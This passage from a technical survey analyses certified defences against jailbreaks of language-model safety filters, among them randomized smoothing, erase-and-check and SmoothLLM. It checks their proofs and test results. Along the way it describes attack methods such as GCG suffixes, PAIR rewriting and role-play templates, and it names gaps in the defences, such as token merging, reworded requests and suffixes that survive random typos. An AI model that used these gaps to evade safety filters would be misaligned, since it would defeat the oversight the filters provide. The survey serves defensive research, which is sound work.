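The best certified radius is 2.02 tokens, for GPT-4o with random replacement. It covers prompts of the same length as the original that differ from it in about two positions, anywhere in the text. As with Gaussian noise, model size affects the radius only through p_A. Chen and colleagues also certified a kernel that replaces single characters. Its radius with GPT-4o is 3.84 characters, which may be less than one word.

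In theory, random replacement is never worse than masking if both have the same p_A and β is not extremely close to 1. Filling the masks with random tokens (and altering a few of the visible ones) turns a masked prompt into a randomly altered one. The altered prompt therefore contains no more information about the original than the masked one, so two originals are at least as hard to tell apart. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the difference between the two methods almost vanishes.

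In practice, p_A is often lower with random replacement than with masking, because random replacement doesn't mark which tokens were changed. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the purifier in front of the Llama-3-8B filter, the radius was 2.76 with masking and 1.42 with random replacement. With Vicuna or Llama-3 as the purifier, the radius was zero for both kernels. Vicuna often repeated its instructions instead of restoring the text.

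Running all the certification experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours. Each combination of filter and kernel required 50 million noisy copies, a million for each of 50 short prompts. Most of these samples did not improve the result. The average radius for masking would still have been 1.64 with 100,000 copies per prompt, and 1.39 with 10,000.

### Suffixes and padding

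For suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues raised β to 0.25. They appended 20 repetitions of a padding string to the prompt and applied the kernel to everything after the tenth token, because a defender can't know where the request ends and a suffix begins. With Llama-3-8B as the filter, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement.

The abstract of an earlier version claimed robustness "against any possible attack" with an average suffix length of 6.41. The current version explains that this figure counts substitutions within the padded region and does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix. The proof compares prompts of equal length, but appending a suffix makes the prompt longer, so a six-token suffix amounts to six substitutions only if it overwrites six padding tokens. The current version also excludes insertions, deletions and very long handwritten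 jailbreaks. The earlier version reported a false-positive rate of 0 and said that random replacement always beats masking, and the current version adds conditions to both statements.

The suffix radius depends mostly on the choice of β and τ. With β = 0.25, the shared copies make up 0.000061 of the total for seven changed tokens and 0.000015 for eight, so masking cannot certify more than seven tokens with any filter. The measured average is 6.57 against this limit of 7, 3.87 against a limit of 4 at β = 0.1, and 12.35 against a limit of 14 at β = 0.5, so a better filter could add very little.

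More masking raises the limit on the certified radius. At β = 1 the radius is infinite, because the filter reads only the first ten tokens. But it then misses any request that turns harmful after those tokens, and it still flags a request that the suffix has made harmless.

### How many tokens carry the meaning

A very large robustness radius would be undesirable even if a verifier could prove it, because a single edit can change what a prompt means. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens that must be removed from a prompt to eliminate its harmful intent. Changing K tokens can therefore make the prompt harmless, so a judge that labels prompts by their meaning could not have a robustness radius above K − 1.

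They estimated K themselves for each of the 50 prompts, without a second set of annotations to check their judgement. The average of K − 1 was 2.12, so GPT-4o's 2.02 looks almost as high as a certificate can be.

However, the limit of 2.12 applies to the prompt's meaning, not to the filter, which may keep flagging a prompt after the harmful meaning has gone. The theory therefore allows the radius of 2.76 with GPT-4o as purifier. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reconstructs a harmful-looking request from the remaining context. If their annotations are right, a larger radius is a worse result, because some prompts in that certified set are harmless and the certificate guarantees that the smoothed filter labels them harmful.

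The same idea limits p_A. If the masks cover all K essential tokens, nothing harmful remains in the copy, and a filter that judges correctly won't flag it. This means p_A is at most 1 − β^K. Substituting this maximum into the masking formula with d = K gives a bound of zero, so masking cannot certify K changes for such a filter at any threshold.

To test longer prompts, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times in a row and certified the result with Llama-3-8B. An attacker must remove the harmful meaning from every repetition, so the semantic limit rises quickly.

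| Repetitions | Annotated semantic limit | Masking, β = 0.1 | Masking, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 3.88 | 6.84 |

The certified radii level off just below 4 and 7 because β⁵ and β⁸ are below τ, while the semantic limit keeps rising. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gap to noise being more likely to remove essential information from a longer request, which doesn't fit their own formula. Repetition makes the masks less likely to hide every statement of the request, and the rise from 1.44 to 6.84 suggests that the filter recognised the longer prompts more reliably. Natural long prompts may behave differently, since they rarely state the harmful request five times.

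It might help to use a kernel that spares the tokens that matter most, but an attacker's edits would then also influence which tokens receive noise, and nobody has a practical way to certify such a kernel tightly. It might also help for the verifier to measure the filter's score at several reference prompts instead of one, which would rule out some worst-case filters. Chen and colleagues propose this as a linear program but have not tested it.

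### Majority votes on a few visible words

Text classifiers with no natural "harmful" label need ordinary majority voting, and this requires much heavier masking. RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues for small text classifiers, hides a fixed share of the words. If a text has n words and the kernel leaves s of them visible, the probability that none of d changed words is visible is

q = C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

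where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. As before, the right label can lose at most a share 1 − q of the votes.

The majority prediction is guaranteed to survive d changed words only if q, the probability that none of them is visible, is above one half. Even a perfect classifier must therefore be shown fewer than half the words for one change, about 29% for two and 13% for five. In a 40-word news article with four visible words, q is 0.57 for five changes, so the classifier must choose the majority class with a probability of about 0.93 when no words are changed.

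Some tasks can be done with most of the words hidden. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of news items on four topics, against any change of five words. Four visible words are often enough to tell sport from business. For SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the equivalent radius was two words. A 12-word harmful request with 13% of its words visible has only one or two left, which will rarely show what the user wants.

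Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply the same kind of masking to chat prompts. They always keep the system prompt and the chat template, which an outside attacker can't edit, and keep k tokens sampled from the user's text. They block the model's attention to the other tokens instead of replacing them with mask symbols, which a chat model has never seen, and the visible tokens keep their original positions. They also fine-tune the model on prompts with missing tokens to teach it to infer intent from fragments. This can raise p_A, the only quantity in the certificate that depends on the model.

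In their tests on Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and performance on harmless prompts was 94.1%. The certificate does not guarantee these results. Cheng and colleagues certify d changes if the winning label's lead in vote share exceeds 1 − 2q. This condition is too weak because each label's share can move by up to 1 − q. The lead can therefore shrink by up to 2 − 2q, so the condition should require a lead above that amount.

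With this error, the condition can certify a prompt that an attack would break. Suppose a prompt has ten user tokens, each copy shows four of them, and every copy gets the right label, so the lead is 1. If an attacker changes six tokens, only one of the 210 possible selections avoids all of them, so 1 − 2q is 0.99. The lead is larger than this, so the condition certifies the prompt. Yet a model that fails whenever it sees a changed token would get 209 of the 210 copies wrong. The correct condition certifies the prompt against only one changed token.

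The certificate from Cheng and colleagues covers only token substitutions, because the formula for q counts changed positions in a text of fixed length, but they say that the attacker may also insert or delete tokens. They also call the certificate deterministic, although their algorithm estimates the vote shares by sampling and allows a failure probability, typically 0.001.

### Synonyms

An attacker who may only use synonyms leaves more in common between the original and the attacked text. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with a random choice from a list of the word and its synonyms. Ye, Gong and Liu used it to certify BERT on film and product reviews, at a time when bound propagation could not handle models of that size. Chen and colleagues point out that the proof has the same structure as the one for masking. In both proofs, a noisy copy is either equally likely under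 the two texts or can come from only one of them.

Suppose every list has ten entries, and a word shares nine of them with any synonym an attacker might choose. The original and altered texts then have 90% of their noisy copies in common after one change and 59% after five. The majority vote is guaranteed not to change after five swaps if p_A is above 0.91. Masking with β = 0.1 would leave only one copy in 100,000 in common after five changes. If all synonyms share the same list, the attacker gains nothing by swapping them, however many words are changed. The guarantee still doesn't cover adversarial suffixes, because they aren't synonym swaps. Widening the lists to the whole vocabulary gives the uniform kernel and its small radii.

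*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with synonyms for larger language models. It uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then hides some of the remaining words, fills the gaps with similar words, and groups the resulting texts by meaning. Only texts in the largest group count in the vote. Wang and colleagues apply the method to text classification, mathematical word problems and jailbreak defence.

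They certify a prediction when its lead exceeds 2γ(1 − q). With γ = 1, this is the correct version of the condition in Cheng and colleagues' paper. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how stable the classifier is when the method fills in the hidden words, and a smaller γ gives a larger radius. A γ below 1 is sound only if it holds for every altered text in the set, which samples from the original text alone can't show.

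The way the method fills the gaps also conflicts with the masking proof, which relies on a hidden word having no influence on the noisy copy. To avoid querying a language model, Wang and colleagues use WordNet, a dictionary of related words, along with embedding similarity. Looking up a synonym requires the original word, so an attacker's word can influence the copy even when the kernel has hidden it.

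Voting only within the largest group can also break the guarantee. Suppose 57% of the noisy copies form one group and all get the right label, while the other 43% form a second group and get the wrong one. The method discards the second group, so the vote is unanimous and the lead is 1. With γ = 1 and q = 0.9, a lead above 0.2 is enough for a certificate. But an edit can affect a tenth of the copies. If these move to the second group, that group grows to 53% and becomes the largest, so the label flips. Without the grouping, the lead would have been 0.14, too small for a certificate.

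The radius also counts changed words in the shortened text, but users and attackers edit the full prompt. A single edit there could alter the ranking and so change several of the words that remain. A radius of two therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to two edits of the prompt.

### Insertions and deletions

All of these kernels compare texts of equal length. RS-Del (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) also covers insertions and deletions. It deletes each token with probability β and joins the remaining tokens. Its certificate uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

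If an attacker inserts m tokens, the kernel deletes all of them with probability β^m. The rest is then an ordinary noisy copy of the original prompt, which the filter flags with probability p_A. The attacked score is therefore at least

β^m · p_A.

For substitutions, the bound is the same as for masking. The insertion bound is far less sensitive to p_A because insertions leave the original prompt intact. With β = 0.25 and Chen and colleagues' threshold, lowering the clean probability from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces the number of certified insertions only from seven tokens to six, while the number of certified substitutions falls from two to zero. Insertions can go anywhere in the prompt, so the insertion bound also covers suffixes.

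Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a network that detects malware from the bytes of a file, and reported 91% certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128 bytes. That radius is much larger than any for prompts, but files are also much longer. Under majority voting, a radius of 128 requires a deletion rate of at least 99.46%. At that rate, a file of one million bytes would still have about 5,000 bytes left, whereas a 20-token prompt would usually have no tokens left.

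The same group's AdaptDel (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to each text because the best rate depends on the text's length. On language tasks, it reports that the median certified set contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than with earlier certificates. An improvement of this size can mean that the certified radius grew only from zero to five words, since there are about 10³⁰ ways to change five words in a 100-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000 words.

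### Noise on the embeddings

A radius that counts only changed tokens treats every substitution as equally serious, so replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" uses as much of the radius as replacing it with "bomb". *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) presents DCRS, a method that selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate depends on both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move.

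Adding noise to embeddings should help most against synonyms and other replacements with similar embeddings. If an attacker can choose any token, the certificate must allow for the largest distance between embeddings in the vocabulary. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so developers can apply DCRS to their own models, but outside customers who can only send text can't use it.

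DCRS handles suffixes by padding the prompt with dummy tokens, which the suffix then replaces. The paper describes its guarantee as covering arbitrary suffixes under a fixed-length threat model. The suffix can have any content, as long as it fits into the padding.

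## Erase-and-check

Smoothing certifies only small changes to a prompt, because a random copy rarely hides all of the attacker's tokens at once. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes tokens systematically instead. It runs a safety filter on every shortened version of the prompt and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has only added tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request.

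### The algorithm and its proof

In the simplest mode, the defender expects an adversarial suffix and chooses a maximum erase length d. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then deletes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. As soon as the filter flags a version, the procedure labels the original prompt harmful. If the filter flags none, it labels the prompt safe.

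Suppose an attacker appends six nonsense tokens to a request for bomb-making instructions, and d is 10. The first five deletions leave part of the suffix in place, and the filter may miss the request each time. The sixth leaves exactly the original request. The remaining four cut into the request, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

The general proof is just as short. Let P be a harmful prompt and let the suffix have at most d tokens. Deleting as many tokens as the suffix contains gives back P, so the filter gets to check P. If it flags P, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains and however much the attacker knows about the filter. If the filter's answers vary and it flags P with probability p, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt with probability at least p. Averaging over a set of harmful prompts gives

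share of attacked prompts flagged ≥ share of clean prompts that the filter flags.

One can therefore find the certified accuracy just by running the filter on unaltered harmful prompts and counting how many it flags. A longer erase length d requires more filter calls and causes more false alarms, but it doesn't change the certified accuracy.

Like smoothing, erase-and-check works with a filter of any size, but the filter can be less reliable. At Chen and colleagues' main settings, the filter had to flag at least 90% of the masked copies for masking to certify against a change to a single token. With erase-and-check, a filter that flags a request half the time gives a 50% chance of catching every attacked version of it.

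### Suffixes, blocks and scattered tokens

An attacker may also put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. In what Kumar and colleagues call insertion mode, the attacker adds one continuous block anywhere in the prompt, and the procedure tries deleting every block of up to d tokens. In infusion mode, the attacker scatters single tokens through the prompt, and the procedure tries deleting every subset of up to d tokens. The same proof applies because one of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added.

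The number of filter calls differs enormously between the modes. The table counts them for a prompt that has 100 tokens, including the attacker's.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each, anywhere | about 1.3 million |
| Any six tokens, anywhere | about 1.3 billion |

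Checking for adversarial suffixes takes little compute because each additional token of suffix length adds only one check. A defender could check all 1,000 opening segments of a 1,000-token prompt, and the certificate would then cover suffixes of every length. Checking for scattered tokens quickly becomes impractical. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, and they included this mode to show that the method could adapt if one appeared.

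All of these modes cover only additions. If the attacker replaces "bomb" with a synonym or a misspelling, deleting tokens cannot restore the original word. Deleting the replacement leaves a gap, so certifying against k replaced tokens would require the filter to flag the request with any k of its tokens missing. "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" is harmless without its last word, so this requirement already fails for one replacement. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

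Another gap arises because attackers send text, which the defender must split into tokens. Kumar and colleagues consider an insertion that splits one of the request's tokens in two. This is harmless because the procedure turns the remaining tokens back into text before running the filter. But a suffix can also merge with the request. If the request ends in "bomb" and the suffix begins with "ard", the tokenizer may read "bombard" as a single token. Deleting that token turns "make a bombard" into "make a", so the filter never checks "make a bomb". Deleting characters instead of tokens would solve this but take several times as many filter calls.

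### Results with two filters

The experiments used two models as filters, both now old. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". They trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model from 2019, on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 safe prompts written by ChatGPT.

Llama 2's 92% detection rate was measured on all 520 AdvBench requests, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 held-out test requests. By the theorem, these rates are also the certified accuracies in every mode. However, a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The test requests also came from the same collection as the training requests, and Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that many existing datasets of harmful requests contain duplicates. DistilBERT may therefore have been trained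 on requests very similar to its test requests, and could do considerably worse on requests from other sources.

In suffix mode, with erase lengths of up to 30, erase-and-check let through at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The next table shows DistilBERT's results in the other modes, with running times on one A100 GPU.

| Mode | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts let through | Time per prompt |
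|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| One block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

The 98.3% figure corresponds to two false alarms among 120 safe prompts. For single blocks, the time barely rises between erase lengths of 10 and 30 because the prompts have only 8 to 30 tokens, with an average of about 14, and most are too short to contain a 20-token block.

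The 28-second figure for six scattered tokens also applies only to short prompts. A 14-token prompt has about 6,500 versions to check in this mode, while a 100-token prompt has 1.3 billion. The reported times imply a rate of very roughly a few hundred versions per second. At that rate, the 100-token prompt would take several weeks.

DistilBERT ran up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 on suffixes and up to 40 times faster on inserted blocks. Because Llama 2 was so slow, Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens per block and three scattered tokens when they used it.

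### Certifying only harmful prompts

Erase-and-check can label a prompt harmful when only one version of it is flagged because the certificate covers only harmful prompts. An attacker may try to make a harmful prompt look safe, but Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want to make their own safe prompt look harmful, since the chatbot would then refuse it. If the certificate also had to cover safe prompts, one flagged version would not be enough to label a prompt harmful, because an attacker might have caused the flag.

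To see how much this helps, Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a form of smoothing that uses the same suffix deletions but takes a majority vote. If the filter flags s of the versions of a clean prompt, the longest suffix that majority voting could certify has at most

min(s − 1, d/2) tokens,

with d/2 rounded down. Each suffix token adds a new version that the attacker may have designed to look safe, and these versions must not make up half of the vote. With d = 20, the limit is therefore 10 tokens at best. It is often much lower, because a harmful request soon stops being recognisable as the procedure deletes its ending. If the filter flags only the complete request, s is 1 and majority voting can't certify any suffix. On 50 AdvBench prompts, even this upper limit was well below what erase-and-check certified.

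This comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, which doesn't have to use a majority vote. The filters of Chen and colleagues needed far fewer flags than a majority. Their certificates still covered only a few tokens, but they cover replaced tokens, which erase-and-check can't cover.

Certifying only harmful prompts also lets third parties get a user's safe request blocked. If a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, for example, and the page's author has included a sentence that the filter flags, erase-and-check will block the request. The argument that nobody wants to make a safe prompt look harmful therefore applies only when the user wrote the whole prompt.

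### How false alarms accumulate

A safe prompt gets through only if the filter accepts every version of it. If the filter wrongly flagged each of m versions independently with probability f, the overall false-alarm rate would be

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If f is one in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is 2% for the 21 versions in suffix mode and 84% for the 1,811 versions in insertion mode. With six scattered tokens, a false alarm would be almost certain.

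The measured rates were much lower, partly because the filter's errors are not independent. The versions of a prompt overlap heavily, so a filter that accepts a question about Marie Curie will usually also accept it without its last word. Kumar and colleagues also prepared both filters for fragments by telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear or incomplete, and by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labeled "safe".

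The test prompts also helped keep false alarms low. They were short, so they had few versions to check, and topics such as solar energy, Halloween traditions and supply and demand are unlikely to produce a harmful-looking fragment. Real users write longer prompts on more sensitive subjects, so the false-alarm rate in practice would probably be higher. Even on these easy prompts, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster with inserted blocks than with suffixes, because it had more versions to check and so more chances to make a mistake.

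Erase-and-check runs its filter on the full prompt as well as the shortened versions, so it raises at least as many false alarms as the filter alone. Recent filters still make many errors on harder tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a filter that flagged 26.8% of harmless inputs and missed 15.6% of harmful ones across its test suite. Of the 35 filters in the comparison, 25 raised fewer false alarms, but only eight missed fewer harmful inputs. Used in erase-and-check, the HiveTraceGuard-Pro filter would have a certified accuracy of 84.4% on the suite and would block at least 26.8% of the harmless inputs. Over several rounds of additional training, the filter repeatedly either detected more disguised harmful requests but raised more false alarms on disguised harmless ones, or raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful requests.

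### Hard cases

Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter, because deleting tokens can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one. "Explain how to build a bomb calorimeter" is about a laboratory device for measuring heat. Without its last word, it is a request to build a bomb, and the filter would correctly flag it. Deleting scattered tokens creates more of these cases. For example, deleting three words from "How do I kill the weeds my neighbour planted?" leaves "How do I kill my neighbour?"

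The theorem makes these errors unavoidable. "Calorimeter" can be read as a suffix added to a harmful request. If the filter flags the shorter request, erase-and-check must flag the longer one too, because it has no information about who added the word or why. The certificate likewise guarantees the label "harmful" for Chen and colleagues' example, in which a suffix makes a harmful request harmless. Such errors make the chatbot less useful but not less safe.

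A suffix can also make a harmless request harmful. For example, a prompt might begin "Describe the history of explosives" and continue "and explain how to make one at home". The filter correctly accepts the first part, so that part has no certificate. But the filter also checks the full prompt. If it flags the combined request, the certificate covers that request against up to d further tokens that an attacker appends to disguise it.

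Erase-and-check guarantees that it will detect a harmful request with an adversarial suffix only if the filter flags the request without the suffix. If the filter misses the request, erase-and-check may still catch it by chance, because the filter may flag a fragment of it. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of AdvBench, but this average over a fixed list is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who can reword a request until the filter accepts it and then append a suffix that makes the chatbot comply. The guarantee for the original request does not extend to the reworded one, which counts as a new prompt.

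Handwritten jailbreaks often spread the harmful request over a whole story or role-play. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 prompts, many of this kind, and tested them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded about as often with erase-and-check as without it, even when it deleted up to half of the prompt. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper wrongly describes erase-and-check as a majority vote. The pattern is still plausible, because prompts that spread out the request have no added block whose removal would expose a plainer one.

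### An independent test

Chao and colleagues tested erase-and-check on 100 harmful requests with an erase length of 20. Their filter was Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against two chat models, with and without the defence. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the chatbot complies. AIM is a popular role-play template, and the last attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search.

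| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, erase-and-check | GPT-4, no defence | GPT-4, erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | 80% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| AIM | 90% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Template and random search | 89% | 24% | 78% | 10% |

Chao and colleagues considered erase-and-check the most solid of the defences they compared. Yet 17% of the GCG attacks on Vicuna worked, even though GCG suffixes normally have 20 tokens, which is within the erase length. The most likely explanation is that Llama Guard failed to recognise some of the requests as harmful even without a suffix. It missed 60.9% of the harmful cases on a related task, deciding whether a prompt and its answer together amounted to a successful jailbreak.

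The PAIR and AIM attacks rewrite or wrap the request, so the suffix certificate doesn't cover them, but almost none got through. Llama Guard presumably recognised the full prompts or some of their fragments. Chao and colleagues did not evaluate Llama Guard alone as a defence, so it is unclear how much the deletions contributed.

The attackers in this test reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models. Chao and colleagues point out that an attack designed for the defence might succeed more often. They also tried 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as a question about businesses that had illegally used charitable donations, and the defences didn't substantially raise the refusal rate. These requests are a harder test than questions about Halloween, but the result is reassuring only for Vicuna, which refused 9% of them without any defence. Llama 2 already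 refused more than 60%, which left fewer requests on which the filter could cause a false refusal.

### Faster variants without a certificate

Because the full procedure can take many filter calls, Kumar and colleagues also proposed three shortcuts, which they tested with DistilBERT against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. When DistilBERT ran without deletions, 12-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past it.

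RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With a 30% sample, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. RandEC has no certificate because the sample may leave out the one version that equals the original request. If the filter always flags the original request, the proof would guarantee detection only 30% of the time. The measured rate was much higher, so the filter must also have flagged versions that still contained part of the suffix or lacked part of the request.

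GreedyEC tries deleting each token, keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's score for "harmful", and repeats this on the shortened prompt. After nine rounds it caught over 94% of attacked prompts, in less than 0.06 seconds each, while mislabelling fewer than 4% of safe prompts. On a 100-token prompt, nine rounds take fewer than 900 filter calls, and the defender doesn't have to know where the attacker added tokens. But nine deletions can't remove a 20-token suffix, so the filter never checks the original request. Even with more rounds, choosing the best single deletion at each step may not recover that request.

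GradEC gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the filter's gradients to search for weights that make the prompt look harmful. At each step, it rounds the weights to decide which tokens to drop and runs the filter on the rest. After 100 steps, it detected 76% of the attacked prompts, in under 0.4 seconds each. The search can end on the wrong set of tokens, so GradEC has no certificate either. It also needs access to the filter's internals.

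These detection rates may overstate the shortcuts' robustness, because the GCG search targeted DistilBERT alone. An attacker who knew about the deletions could look for a suffix that still works after losing some of its tokens. The full procedure always checks the original request, so it would still detect such an attack if the filter recognises that request as harmful.

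## SmoothLLM and certificates that assume something about the attack

The certificates for token smoothing and erase-and-check hold for any prompt inside the perturbation set. The guarantee in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) can cover whole adversarial suffixes and takes only about ten queries, but it assumes that a suffix stops working once a few of its characters change.

### Random typos and a vote

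The idea for SmoothLLM came from the observation that GCG suffixes can stop working when some of their characters change. Without a defence, the suffixes worked on 98% of harmful requests to the chatbot Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. When Robey and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in each suffix, the success rate could fall below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each copy. The simplest version, called swapping, replaces the characters at random positions with random characters from an alphabet of 100. Other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know where an adversarial suffix begins.

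The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority, and a tie counts as "not a jailbreak". If most answers are labelled jailbreaks, the user receives one of them. This is necessary because, for GCG, the judge only checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it also labelled ordinary helpful answers as jailbreaks, and these have to reach the user.

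### The k-unstable assumption

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if changing k or more of its characters makes the jailbreak fail and changing fewer does not. If we assume that a suffix is k-unstable, we can calculate the probability that the defence succeeds by counting.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM picks M positions to change. The number X of picks that land in the suffix has a hypergeometric distribution:

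P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The numerator counts the ways to pick i positions in the suffix and the rest elsewhere, and the denominator counts all possible picks. If every replacement differs from the old character, the attack fails on a copy exactly when X is at least k. The probability of this is called α. (A random replacement matches the old character one time in 100, which Robey and colleagues also account for.)

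The copies are independent, so the number on which the attack fails has a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of them:

defence probability = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Robey and colleagues mistakenly print C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). If one character changes in a four-character prompt whose last three characters are the suffix, the chance of hitting the suffix is 3/4, but the printed formula gives 1/4. Their plots show far higher defence probabilities than the printed formula could produce, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

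For example, if SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, ten of the changes land in the suffix on average. If k is 6, α is 0.978. With ten copies, the defence fails only if the attack works on at least six, which happens about once in 44 million attempts.

### How this differs from a worst-case certificate

The perturbation set of a worst-case certificate depends only on the text, so anyone can check, for example, whether two prompts differ in at most two tokens. But whether a suffix is k-unstable depends on how the chatbot responds to altered versions of it, so a defender can't tell by reading it. The attacker chooses the suffix and may look for one that isn't k-unstable. Ordinary English remains readable with a few typos, so a jailbreak in plain English could easily still work after SmoothLLM changes some of its characters.

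Taken literally, the assumption that a suffix is 6-unstable also means that every string of the same length that differs from it in six or more places must fail on the same request. If two suffixes of equal length differ that much and both work, neither is 6-unstable. The calculation needs only the weaker condition that random changes break the suffix, but an attacker can look for suffixes that survive them.

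The assumption is also why SmoothLLM needs so few queries. Ordinary randomized smoothing must estimate the clean probability from thousands of samples, but SmoothLLM calculates α from the assumption by counting. Without the assumption, the best certificate for random character replacement covers only about four characters on average.

Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defence. GCG requires gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so they attacked a substitute that changes tokens instead of characters and used the resulting suffixes against SmoothLLM. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence that robust suffixes don't exist, because randomness can hide a model's weaknesses from an attack search without removing them, as Chen and colleagues warn.

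### Testing the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks stop working after k changes. They generated jailbreaks for 500 harmful requests with GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. They then changed more and more characters and measured how often the jailbreaks still worked on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

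The success rate declined gradually, and in every setting a curve of the form

success rate after i changes = a · e^(−bi) + c

fitted the data well. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c was 0.013. The fitted rate falls from about 31% with no changes to 4.4% after six, and then levels off at 1.3%.

Their explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same independent chance p of breaking the attack, the probability that the attack survives i changes decays exponentially as (1 − p)^i. The fitted b corresponds to a p of about 31%. The floor c represents attacks that survive no matter how many characters change.

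With patches, the success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at 4.3%. PAIR prompts were generally more robust than GCG suffixes, presumably because they persuade the chatbot through their meaning rather than an exact string.

A floor above zero means that the strict assumption fails for some suffixes at every k. But the judge may have misclassified some of the apparent successes. Robey and colleagues found that Llama 2 sometimes answered heavily altered prompts by saying they made no sense. Their judge counted these answers as jailbreaks because they contained none of the listed refusal phrases. If the same happened in the later experiments, the true floor is lower than the fitted one.

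Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original guarantee overly conservative. If its assumption about the attack is false, however, the guarantee overstates how much protection the defence provides.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak works with probability at most ε on a random copy in which at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting ε to zero gives a strict guarantee that k changes are enough to stop the jailbreak.

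The new α has a simple lower bound. With probability P(X ≥ k), enough changes land in the suffix, and the attack then fails at least a share 1 − ε of the time. If too few land there, the bound assumes that the attack always works. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k).

In the 240-character example, P(X ≥ 6) is 0.978. With ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929. With ten copies, the defence probability is still above 99.99%, but the maximum failure rate rises from about one in 44 million under the strict assumption to about one in 48,000.

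Kumarappan and Mehrotra use this example to show how an operator could choose the settings. The operator wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. They say ten copies are typically sufficient, but by their formula two copies would stop 99.5% of attacks, because a tie counts as a win for the defender.

The same procedure can also show that no guarantee is available. With patches, the fitted success rate on Llama 2 doesn't fall below 5% until 28 characters have changed, and SmoothLLM changes only 24 in this example. If an operator requires an ε of 1%, even swaps don't achieve it at any k, because their fitted success rate never falls below 1.3%.

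### What ε bounds

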